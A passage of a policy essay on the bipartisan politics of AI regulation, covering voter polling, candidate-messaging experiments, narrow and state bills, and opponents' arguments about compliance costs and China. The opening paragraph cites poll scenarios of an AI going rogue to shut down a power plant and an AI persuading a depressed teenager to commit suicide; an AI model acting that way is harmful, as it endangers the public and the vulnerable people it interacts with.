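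Voters may be less moved by warnings of catastrophe than by stories about harm to children, but laws that punish companies for either kind of harm may be equally popular. Toscano and Stone found that 69 percent of voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, almost the same as the 70 percent who wanted them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support in the Republican-leaning states they studied was at least as high in most cases.

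They also ran an experiment about candidates. Each respondent heard that a local Democratic or Republican candidate held one position on AI and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, particularly with their own party's voters. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fairly trustworthy, even though people predict their own votes badly.

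The evidence for the other proposals is thinner:

- **Messengers from both parties.** In May 2026, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Trump and Biden on AI, published Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). They called for tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Barber and Pope's experiments suggest that a Republican messenger could matter a great deal, but there seems to be no published test of a joint appeal on AI.
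- **Narrow bills.** Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports lopsided support for one measure, testing before release. It doesn't show whether a narrow bill divides the parties less than a broad one. The state cases of Jacobson and colleagues, including their examples of subsystem shopping, don't settle it either, because all of those bills became law.
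- **State action.** Toscano and Stone found that 62 percent of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI. No test shows whether a safety law in a Republican state would reassure Republicans elsewhere, and Utah's failure removed an early chance to find out.
- **Avoiding loaded labels.** Some advocates want to keep catastrophic risk separate from disputes over biased AI, without attacking the people who work on bias. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes opening with the public's right to a say in decisions that affect everyone. The message test supports avoiding extinction as an opening line, but a pollster could easily go further and describe the same bill as "AI safety" to half a sample and "AI security" to the other half.

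### The view that broad support would be a mistake

Opponents of AI rules think the rules would do more harm than good. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes two beliefs behind Leading the Future's opposition: that regulation protects established companies and that it helps China. The first belief rests on the fixed costs of compliance. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford an audit program that costs $10 million a year, but the same program would ruin a company with $20 million. Andreessen also claims that developing AI is a moral obligation, because slower progress would leave people without cures or higher incomes. If these harms outweigh the benefits, agreement between the parties would be dangerous, because neither would want to repeal the rules.

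Not everyone who holds this view dismisses public opinion. A conservative column published by WCBM concedes that some worries about AI have merit, but it calls the attempt to "regulate their way to safety" flawed and cites that attempt as a reason to vote Republican. Others doubt that voters want what regulators deliver. Saunders discusses a paper by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group with technology companies as partners. The paper cites a 2024 poll in which 87 percent of voters supported federal action on data security but only 29 percent supported suing Meta over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp. On this reading, people want protection from particular harms and have little interest in attacking the companies.

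Opponents are right that a popular rule can still be a bad one, and polls can't show whether an audit would catch a dangerous model. But Vorland's evidence is weak evidence against safety testing, which is more like data security than a merger lawsuit. The argument about small companies is strong against a license that every developer must obtain, but weaker against laws such as SB 53, which put their main duties on the largest developers. The strength of the argument about China depends on how long a rule would delay American models, and a pause would delay them far more than a requirement to report incidents.

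Opponents can also win without changing the public's mind. They need only 41 senators to sustain a filibuster, and they would probably have them if the parties were clearly divided.
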